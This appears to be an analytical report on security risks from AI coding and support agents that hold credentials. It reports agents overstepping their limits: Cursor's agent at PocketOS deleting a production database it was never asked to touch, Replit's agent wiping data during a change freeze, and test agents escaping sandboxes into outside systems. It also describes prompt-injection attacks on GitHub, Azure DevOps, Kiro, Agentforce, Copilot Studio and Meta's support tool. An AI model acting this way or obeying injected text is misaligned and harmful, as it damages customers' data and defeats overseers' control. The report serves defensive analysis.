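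Milder overstepping is more common. Anthropic writes that during coding tasks in training, Opus 5 frequently added fixes, tests and files that nobody had requested. In one case a user asked only for an explanation of some code, and the model fixed a bug it found. Many developers would welcome that, but the habit is riskier in an agent that can change a live system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the newer model is much less likely to act outside its boundaries or do things that are hard to reverse.

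### Laboratory agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems.

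These were tests of hacking ability, and ordinary companies don't give their agents that kind of work. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face incident arose from difficult problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model attacks software to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI later planted extra targets in the equipment around some of the hardest problems to see whether models would cheat. Without its usual cyber safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Based on its own retrospective testing, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

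An ordinary company is safer in that its agents have less reason to attack anything. But it may be less safe if its agents hold credentials for live systems, because they can do damage there without finding a software flaw. A company that keeps no transcripts also could not carry out the transcript review Anthropic did when it learned of OpenAI's incident.

### Why text can steer an agent

The program that runs an agent combines the company's instructions, the user's request and the results from tools into one sequence of text. It labels the parts, and training teaches the model to give some of them more authority than others. But the model processes the labels and the contents in the same way, and nothing outside the model enforces these differences in authority.

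Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into form fields meant for names. Programmers largely solved it by sending the program's command separately from the user's text, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model, according to Superalign, a website on AI security. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has made a similar admission.

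A company can't have its agent ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because some tasks require following them. A developer may ask a coding agent to follow the setup guide in a repository, and a support agent has to act on customers' requests. The agent must work out which instructions serve its user's purpose, and attackers can write instructions that appear to serve it.

Training makes agents harder to steer with injected instructions. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker. In its internal tests, the share of injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra. These tests use the same family of automated attackers as the training, so they may overstate how well Astra would resist an unfamiliar attack.

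### Private data, untrusted text and an outward channel

Prompt injection is especially dangerous when an agent can read private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted text telling the agent to send him the private data. The GitHub attack that Milanta and Beurer-Kellner reported needed all three conditions, as did ForcedLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Salesforce's agents.

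Access to private records, exposure to outside text and an outward channel can each look harmless alone. An agent that reads private records but no outside text gives a stranger no way to instruct it. One that reads outside text but no private records has little to leak, and one with no outward channel can't pass on what it finds. Different teams may add these abilities months apart without any of them noticing that the agent now has all three.

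An agent can also send information out of the company through channels that are easier to overlook than email, such as a web request, a comment on a public page or a field that a customer can see. Blocking email alone leaves these channels open.

The combination matters for theft, but an attacker who wants to delete records or redirect a payment needs only an agent that reads their text and has permission to make the change. Anthropic warns about agents that can both access private data and act for a user, and adds that one text planted on a public page can affect every agent that reads it.

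### How often prompt injection succeeds

Published success rates for attacks range from a fraction of a percent to over 90%. Much of the difference depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether they can revise the attack after a failure, and what counts as success.

OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on collections of attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. These attacks try to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise systems or make payments. *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) also tests attacks that aim for a result close to what the user asked for, but wrong. *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) gave seven agents 1,024 web-browsing tasks and allowed up to 64 attack attempts on each task, starting with a fixed injection and revising it after each failure.

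| Test | Agent | Success on first attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Gray Swan attacks | GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% (15 attempts) |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% (15 attempts) |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 attempts) |
| *On Task, Off Track*, wrong result | Claude Opus 5 | 3.4% | 7.5% (3 attempts) |
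| *On Task, Off Track*, wrong result | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 32.4% (3 attempts) |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% (up to 64 attempts) |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% (up to 64 attempts) |

The two companies' results are not directly comparable, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't establish which is more robust. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic 1,130, and Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also a greater tendency than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November.

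Attackers do much better when they can keep trying. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 but did much worse once the attacker could revise them. Attacks succeeded against the other five agents on 78.81% to 95.41% of tasks. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise against the exact system they target, and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. This protection is weakest for support agents, because a stranger can easily send them many messages.

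A low attack success rate per attempt can also hide how many scenarios are vulnerable. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000, but these successes were spread over 13 scenarios. An extra safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack to four.

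Safeguards outside the model gave the best result. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios without these safeguards, and in none when the product also screened incoming text and blocked dangerous actions. The Decoder's headline is based on the second result, which applies to Anthropic's own software with those protections on. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

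Attackers can mislead agents more easily than they can make them take openly harmful actions. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when the goal was to change its answer, but 7.90% when the goal was to change something in an application. *On Task, Off Track* found a similar gap for Sol. On the first attempt, 13.7% of attacks meant to cause a wrong result succeeded, compared with 2.1% of those meant to cause a harmful one. Misleading a procurement agent may be enough for an attacker, because a false comparison of quotes can lead to an order.

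*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) reports that 65.1% of 3,000 injection trials on industrial document tasks succeeded, including 62.8% of the procurement trials. Attacks that falsified the content worked best, succeeding in 74% of procurement trials. Success in these trials meant corrupting a document, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would then make a payment.

Newer and more capable models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), an October test of many models, counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised under one scoring method and 15.4% under another. Under the first method, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) put models from the GPT-6 family, including Astra, in control of robot arms, and 81.82% to 90.91% of injections succeeded. Those percentages are consistent with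 as few as 11 cases per setting, and robot arms are very different from office software. The result is still a reason to test an agent with the tools and documents it will actually use, since Astra's resistance in Gray Swan's scenarios evidently did not carry over to robot arms.

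## Coding agents with access to repositories and infrastructure

The damage a coding agent can do depends on which systems it can reach through the access it is given. Most coding agents start with a repository, which is less contained than it looks because software companies automate the steps that carry code from there to their customers. Each step holds credentials, and an agent that can influence one step may be able to use the credentials of the next.

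### From the repository to production

The table shows a route an agent could take from the repository to production, the live system that customers use. For each step, it lists the permission that lets the agent go further and a control that could stop it.

| What the agent has reached | Permission that takes it further | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Reading every file, including old versions and configuration | Keep secrets out of the repository and off the agent's machine, and scan for any that slip in |
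| Stored secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) | Using a secret to log in to another system | Issue tokens that expire quickly and allow few operations |
| Build pipeline | Changing the build instructions, or starting a build that holds credentials | Require review of changes to build files, and give no secrets to builds of unreviewed code |
| Package publishing | Releasing a version that the company's own servers install | Have a person approve each release |
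| Cloud accounts | Changing or deleting live systems and data | Separate testing from production, delay deletions, and keep backups that the account can't delete |

The build pipeline is the automated system that tests code and turns it into a program ready to run. It usually starts when someone submits a change, and it often takes its instructions from files in the same repository. An agent that can edit those files may therefore be able to use credentials it can't read. For example, if the pipeline holds a key for publishing new versions, the agent can add a build step that uses the key. The 2022 study of GitHub workflows found excess privileges in nearly all of them, which suggests that many pipelines have more access than they need.

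VexLint's *Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker put a malicious instruction to Amazon's coding assistant, Q, into an official release in July 2025. He submitted a pull request to a public repository and obtained administrator credentials through a misconfigured GitHub workflow. Users had installed the Q extension more than 964,000 times, though that total does not show how many received the malicious version. An agent with the same permissions as this human attacker could take the same route.

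Short-lived tokens make a stolen or misused secret less valuable. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can already issue an application tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. OpenAI recommends credentials that cover one task and one system.

If a developer has left a cloud token in a file, an agent that can read the file can use the token to go straight from the source code to the live system. This happened at PocketOS in April 2026.

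### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the fullest account of what the agent did.

The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found that its login details were not the ones the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

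The agent needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway commands. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect vehicles and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so every reservation and account made since was missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

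Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. The reply also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them. Crane says the rule matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules, which is better evidence that the agent had been told not to run such commands without a request.

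### The date and the 30 hours

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. The ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) implies the 25th by describing Sunday as the day after the incident. But Crane refers to a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April "the day before our incident", and the security vendor SecurityV0 also gives the 24th. The discrepancy probably arose because Crane published his account on the 25th.

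Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Many reports cite the 30-hour figure. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, misreports it as the length of an outage. The entry's text is marked as AI-generated.

PocketOS's customers were working again before Crane's post appeared, but with large gaps in their data. According to SecurityV0, Railway restored the missing data on Sunday evening, roughly two days after the deletion.

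### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane and Railway agree on the central facts. The agent found a token on the user's machine that allowed it to delete a production volume, and the API carried out the request at once without requiring confirmation. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence because both had reasons to shift the blame. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway was promoting its own tools for agents.

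Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed both, and he quoted Railway's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company also keeps offsite backups for disasters, whether or not customers set up their own. He says that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but that Railway recovered all the data.

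The recovery supports Railway's claim that the data survived. Leib reports that Crane himself later confirmed it and said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. But the offsite copy was of little use to the rental firms on Saturday, because PocketOS could neither see nor restore it without Railway's help.

It is also unclear when Cooper found out. Crane wrote in his first post that he notified Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply from him, but later in the post he wrote that Cooper had not responded publicly. The 30 minutes therefore measure how long Railway took once its chief executive stepped in, and exclude most of the customer's wait.

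The other dispute is over whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones for a single project or one environment within it, and that Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

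Railway's answer only partly addresses Crane's complaint. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, but the project and environment tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict only where a token works. A token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database. A token confined to staging would have protected that database, but it could not have managed the live product's domains. Railway also offers OAuth with finer permissions, but Abdelwahab describes that as a way for outside applications to act for a user.

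### Which single change would have prevented the loss

Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough, because PocketOS already had a rule that covered the case. Replit, another company that offers a coding agent, had the same problem nine months earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent in July 2025 when it wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Lemkin, he had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent evidently could still change the database during the freeze.

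Several enforced controls could have stopped the PocketOS deletion or made it less serious:

- Keeping the token off the machine would have left the agent without the credential it used. PocketOS could have done this by itself, but Crane had no reason to think that a token for managing domains was dangerous.
- A token that worked only for domains would have failed when the agent tried to delete the volume, wherever it found the token. This depended on what Railway offered.
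- Confirmation by a person would have stopped the request, provided the agent couldn't supply the confirmation itself. Crane suggests sending it by text message or email.
- A recent backup outside Railway would have let PocketOS restore most of its data on Friday without waiting for anyone. The deletion would still have interrupted service.
- Delayed deletion would have let someone cancel the request. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API did not.

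If only one thing could change, delayed deletion would be the best choice. PocketOS could have recovered its database in minutes even if the agent had made the same mistake with the same token. Delayed deletion also works whatever the cause of the deletion, including an employee's error or an attacker with a stolen password. PocketOS would probably not have missed the 48-hour deadline, since its customers would have noticed a missing production database almost immediately.

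Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups. The delay would not stop an agent from using the same token to copy the database and send it to a stranger. Restricting what the token can do, or keeping it away from the agent, would reduce both risks. SecurityV0 recommends that companies list every credential an agent can reach from its working folder and remove those its task doesn't need.

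### Injected text in three coding tools

The incidents at PocketOS and Replit involved no attacker, but researchers have found that outsiders can also steer coding agents through text the agents read. This works because a model can't reliably separate instructions from other material. Cases involving GitHub, Azure DevOps and AWS Kiro show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

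In the GitHub attack that Milanta and Beurer-Kellner reported in 2025, the agent's token covered all of a user's repositories, so text in a public one could lead the agent to expose the private ones. According to Securing Intelligence's *Exploiting the Model Context Protocol* (2025), when the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack, the agent read the user's salary, a plan to relocate and the names of personal projects, then put these details in a pull request on the public repository. Anyone could read them there, even if nobody merged the change.

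Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* reports that in July 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in the server that connects agents to this service. An attacker with access to one project could hide instructions in a pull request's description. A human reviewer wouldn't see them on the page, but an agent helping with the review would receive them.

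The agent then has the reviewer's permissions, which may cover projects that the attacker can't open. For example, a contractor with access to a minor project could try to reach the company's main product through the agent of a senior engineer who reviews both. Giving outsiders narrow access may therefore protect a company less than it expects if its staff review the outsiders' work with broadly authorised agents.

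Such an attack would also be hard to investigate. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK environment department Defra, warns that Azure DevOps records everything an agent does under the human user's name, so the log would attribute the agent's actions to the reviewer. Meanwhile, connecting an agent has become easier. On 5 August, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced a version of the server that users don't have to install or host.

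Kiro is a coding tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, Fishbein (2026) reports that text on a web page could lead Kiro to run an attacker's code on a developer's machine without the approval it was supposed to request. She and a colleague reported the flaw in February 2026. AWS told them in April that it had released a fix, and they confirmed that version 0.11.130 was no longer vulnerable.

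The public record of the Kiro flaw is confusing. Fishbein writes that Amazon decided not to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Yet AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a notice from 2 June, describes weak limits on where Kiro could write files and says version 0.11 fixed them. The notice uses a different file as its example, so it may concern a related flaw. In August 2025, AWS (2025) had fixed a problem that let injected instructions run code through Kiro's settings files without human confirmation. A company that relies on a vendor's approval prompts should expect more gaps like these.

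A narrower credential would have helped against the GitHub and Azure DevOps attacks, because both used the agent's access to projects that the task did not involve. It would have helped Kiro's users less, because code running on a developer's machine can use whatever the developer can reach, including files and logins that nobody gave the agent. Running the agent on a separate machine with few credentials, and having the tool block changes to the settings that control it, would protect those users better.

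Approval prompts are a weak control even when they work as intended. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, though many of those requests were no doubt harmless.

### Letting an agent propose a fix but not merge it

In OpenAI's parser-bug example, a private repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent is allowed to inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but not to merge the change or deploy it to production.

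Suppose the agent follows both instructions. It first tries to install the package, and the project's policy on allowed packages should block this. This check has to come before the pull request because installing a package can run code immediately. If the policy fails, the attacker's code may already be running on the agent's machine while the bug fix is still a draft.

The next protection is to limit what that machine can reach. OpenAI recommends controlling outgoing connections to make it harder for the code to send anything to the attacker, and keeping logs to help staff investigate. Keeping production credentials off the machine matters just as much. The ban on merging would not have protected PocketOS's database, because the agent there didn't need to merge anything.

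The agent then edits the security test so that it no longer runs. The repository's rules should block any change that removes a required test, whatever reason the agent gives. If they don't, the edit appears in the draft pull request, where a reviewer can see the changed lines and reject them. The agent has wasted some time and produced a harmful proposal, but the live product is unchanged. If the agent had permission to merge and deploy, it could put the package into the live product and remove the test that might have caught it.

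The arrangement depends on keeping the proposal of a change separate from its merging, and that separation can fail in at least three ways. Opening a pull request may start a build, and if the build has access to secrets, the agent's unreviewed code can use them. In a public repository, opening a pull request also publishes whatever the agent puts in it, as the GitHub attack showed. And the reviewer may rely on an agent that reads the same injected text, in which case the decision to merge isn't independent of the decision to propose.

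A person has to read each change an agent proposes, and agents can write code much faster than people can review it. A team that uses many agents will either wait for its reviewers or let them approve changes with little thought. Some organisations already let automated checks replace human review for certain changes. This is easier to defend for documentation fixes than for changes to build files, which can give an agent a way into production systems.

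### What version control can undo

The best argument for giving coding agents broad access is that their mistakes are unusually easy to reverse. A version control system such as Git keeps earlier versions of every file it tracks and shows which lines changed. If an agent breaks a parser, a developer can restore the old version in minutes. Few other kinds of office work are as easy to undo, since an email can't be unsent and a supplier may not return a payment.

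This is a good reason to let an agent edit code freely on its own branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main code until someone merges it. Asking for approval before each edit there would take a lot of time and prevent little harm. The history needs protection, because some commands can overwrite it. The rule PocketOS's agent quoted named two such commands, but a repository can also be set to reject changes that rewrite its shared history. This works even if the agent ignores the rule.

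Version control does not help once a secret has left the company. Deleting a leaked password from a file leaves it in the repository's history and in every existing copy. The company has to replace the password everywhere it is used and check whether anyone has logged in with it. Some information, such as the salary that the GitHub attack exposed, can't be replaced.

It doesn't cover deleted data either. A repository usually holds the code that creates and uses a database, while customer records are stored elsewhere. PocketOS could have had a complete copy of its code and still not known which customers were due to collect cars on Saturday morning. Only backups or delayed deletion can restore such records.

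A company loses control of a published package as soon as other people install it. The company can withdraw the release and publish a corrected one, but the bad version stays on users' machines until they update, and it may already have run. A faulty change to the company's own live system causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the change charged customers twice for an hour, reversing it stops further errors, but someone still has to find those customers and refund them.

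The recorded harm from coding agents has been mild, but that record comes mostly from edits a developer can undo, so it is weak evidence about agents that also hold credentials for databases, releases or cloud accounts. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent can disclose information in seconds, so even withdrawing its access quickly may be too late. They recommend that a company either forbid actions whose misuse it can't undo or require approval each time. For a coding agent, these actions would include reading production secrets, publishing a package and permanently deleting data.

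## Support agents that can read and change customer records

Mistakes in customer records are harder to repair than mistakes in code, because a customer may miss a delivery or lose an account before anyone corrects the entry. A support agent also has to read whatever customers and strangers send it, so an attacker can reach it without breaking into anything.

### What write access to a CRM includes

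"Write access" to a CRM can mean anything from adding a note to paying out money. The table lists the main permissions separately because they differ a good deal in the harm they can do and the work needed to repair it.

| Permission | What can go wrong | What repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| Editing contact details | Password resets, invoices or parcels go to the wrong person | Restoring the old details and finding out what the wrong person received |
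| Closing cases | A complaint or fraud report gets no further attention | Reopening the case, if anybody notices before a deadline passes |
| Issuing refunds or credits | Money goes to someone with no claim to it | Recovering the payment or writing it off |
| Sending messages | People receive a scam, another customer's data or a promise the company may have to honour | Sending a correction, since nobody can recall the original |
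| Triggering automations | Billing, delivery or marketing systems act on a false entry | Tracing and reversing the effects in each system |

Automations are easy to overlook when assessing what a support agent can do. Many companies set up their CRM so that changing one field triggers actions in other systems. Marking a customer as "moved abroad", for instance, might cancel her service contract, stop her deliveries and issue a final bill. The agent only needs permission to edit that field, because the other systems act with their own credentials, so a list of its permissions would not show that it can cancel a contract.

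Minor chatbot features can also be more powerful than they appear. Many chatbots, for example, will email a customer a transcript of the conversation. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti abused this feature. He forged the sender's address on an email so that the chatbot took him for a genuine customer. He then typed a simple instruction into the chat that got it to write and send what amounted to a phishing email to somebody else. The email came from the company's own support mailbox, so the recipient had good reason to trust it.

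De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who find flaws. The companies evidently took his findings seriously, though one can't tell from the sum how many chatbots have such flaws.

### Harm from reading and harm from writing

Once an agent has disclosed a customer's records, nobody can make them private again, as with a secret that leaks from a repository. A single search may return thousands of records, so an agent can disclose far more than the case it is working on involves.

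Having staff approve outgoing messages only partly addresses this, even for an agent that only drafts replies, as in OpenAI's example. Suppose a customer's message contains an instruction to look up other customers and include their details. The reviewer may notice the details in the draft and refuse to send it. But the agent has already read the records, and the draft itself may leak them. If the draft contains an image hosted on an outside website, with the customers' details written into the image's address, opening the draft can send those details to the website before the reviewer has finished reading.

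OpenAI advises limiting both what the agent can read and where it can send information. An agent handling a complaint about a parcel, for example, could have access only to that customer's case and orders. An injected instruction to look up other customers' records would then fail even if the reviewer missed it.

Harm from changing records is often easier to reverse than harm from reading them, but harder to notice. A wrong address looks like a right one, so staff and other systems will rely on it until something is sent to the wrong place. Restoring the whole database from a backup would erase every correct change made since, so the company needs a change history for each field and a way to identify the wrong edits. The loss depends heavily on how many records the agent changes before somebody notices.

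Either kind of harm can also lead to the other. A stranger who takes over an account through a changed email address can read everything in it, and returning the account to the customer doesn't undo that disclosure.

### ForcedLeak

ForcedLeak shows how an attacker can plant text in a CRM that an employee later triggers. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports a score of 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. The flaw affected organisations that used Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, with Web-to-Lead. Web-to-Lead puts a form on a public website and saves each submission in the CRM as a lead (a possible customer).

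The attack starts when a stranger fills in the form and writes instructions for the agent in the Description field. When an employee later asks the agent to process the new lead, the agent carries out both the employee's request and the stranger's instructions. It searches the CRM for information about other leads and sends what it finds to an outside server as part of a request for an image. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a demonstration in which the planted text mixed harmless instructions with one to collect email addresses.

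Salesforce's list of trusted web domains should have blocked requests to unknown servers. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. An attacker who bought it could receive the data at an address Salesforce still trusted, which also made the theft harder to detect.

Salesforce took back the domain. From 8 September 2025 it also blocked its agents from sending output to web addresses outside a list of trusted ones. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed to the list or risk disrupting the service. Salesforce described the list as a defence for cases where an injection has already succeeded. An agent could still follow an attacker's instructions, but the list would limit where it could send the results.

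Researchers demonstrated ForcedLeak, and there is no known case of anyone using it to steal data. Salesforce declined to answer when The Register (2025) asked whether anyone had abused the flaw. The severity score reflects how much damage an attack could do, so it is not evidence that one took place. The demonstration disclosed data but did not change any customer's record.

The employee in this attack did nothing careless. She asked an ordinary question about a record in her company's CRM, which had stored the stranger's text alongside information from colleagues. A company that screens only live customer messages for injected instructions would miss any that were stored in a record weeks earlier.

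### Later attacks on customer-service platforms

Blocking untrusted web addresses did not prevent every data leak. In April 2026, researchers at Capsule Security disclosed another attack on Agentforce that also began with a public lead form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the agent sent the lead data by email. A restriction on web addresses doesn't necessarily cover email, which many agents need for ordinary work.

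Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Text entered in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could make an agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. The Copilot Studio flaw received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score of 7.5. CSO Online (2026) describes the Agentforce flaw as "critical" but says it reportedly did not meet the requirements for an entry. Microsoft and Salesforce have both released patches. Customers who check only CVE could miss flaws like the one in Agentforce.

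An earlier test better shows how much a support agent could reveal. In 2025, the security vendor Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had created with Copilot Studio, and connected it to a Salesforce test system. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the researchers got the agent to hand over complete CRM records without any human check. An email was enough to start the attack. Microsoft later confirmed that the prompt injection no longer worked, but Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained vulnerable to similar attacks.

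Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows both kinds of harm in one agent. A simple injection made the agent disclose credit card details, and the test also resulted in a trip booked for $0. Limiting what the agent could read would have protected the card details, but preventing the $0 booking required a rule in the booking system, such as rejecting any price the agent had changed.

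The companies behind these demonstrations sell security products and benefit from alarming results. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes Zenity's report as sobering, despite expressing an instinctive suspicion of such reports. The fixes from Microsoft and Salesforce are good evidence that the flaws were real. It is much less clear how often criminals use such attacks.

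An attacker may not need to inject any text if the platform lets them pose as another user. ServiceNow makes software for running help desks and other internal services. Aaron Costello of the security vendor AppOmni found that ServiceNow's chat interface used the same built-in secret across the whole platform and accepted an email address as proof of a user's identity. An attacker could combine these weaknesses to bypass the login checks and run agents with another user's permissions.

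On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed the flaw for most of the customers it hosts, and it published an advisory the following January. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Training a model to resist injected instructions would not have stopped an attack, because the agent would have been obeying what looked like an authorised user.

### The Instagram account takeovers

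In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support tool to take over Instagram accounts on a large scale. The attack worked by sending account-recovery messages to the wrong address. Meta had introduced the tool in March, partly to help people who were locked out of their accounts.

Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes videos in which attackers used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account's owner. They then asked the assistant to link the account to an email address they controlled. The system sent a password reset link to that address, which let the attackers set a new password and log in.

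The targets included the Obama White House account and a senior US Space Force official's account. Attackers also sought short usernames, which sell for high prices. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that some of these changed hands within minutes, while Meta's manual review of a stolen account reportedly took days. Even if a company can reverse a wrongful change of address, it may act too slowly to prevent the loss.

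Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. The real number of takeovers could be lower than 20,225, because Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) tells users only that someone may have entered their accounts, though some reports call the figure a minimum. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites the New York Times as saying that about 34,000 users were affected in some way and roughly 20,000 of their accounts were compromised, which may well be compatible with Meta's figure.

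The reports also differ on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The Decoder wrote that the attackers bypassed it. Meta later said that the attackers could log in only to accounts without it. Meta's version is probably more reliable because the company had access to its own records and made the statement in a legal filing, though it also has an interest in making the damage look smaller.

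Meta says that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code failed to check that the email address the requester supplied matched the one on the account. The Decoder instead treats the incident as prompt injection and cites a comparison to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider doesn't have.

The comparison is apt even if Meta is right about the bug. An ordinary user couldn't send a reset link for someone else's account to a new address, but the assistant could, and it did so for anyone who asked. Calling this prompt injection is less convincing, because the attackers made the kind of request the tool was meant to handle and didn't need to hide instructions in a document or disguise them as coming from Meta. The system failed to establish whether they were entitled to make the request.

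A stricter model might have refused some of the requests, but a locked-out customer and a thief can write the same message. The system that sends the reset link has to check that the destination address belongs to the account, because it has access to the account's records. Meta turned off the tool, cancelled unused links and said it would fix the check before bringing the tool back.

The intruders could also have read direct messages, birth dates and contact details. Meta said it had no evidence of what information, if any, they had accessed, so account owners cannot tell whether theirs was read.

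### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

A company can lose customer data through an agent's credentials even if the agent works as intended. For example, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft, which owns Drift, a chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. The tokens connected Drift to those companies' Salesforce systems.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Unlike ForcedLeak, this was a known theft, and the attackers did not need prompt injection or a mistake by a model.

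The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, which customers often paste into support cases when they ask for help. The internet services company Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data taken from its Salesforce system and replaced them all. Permission to read old support cases can therefore give access to other systems, much as the file containing a token did at PocketOS.

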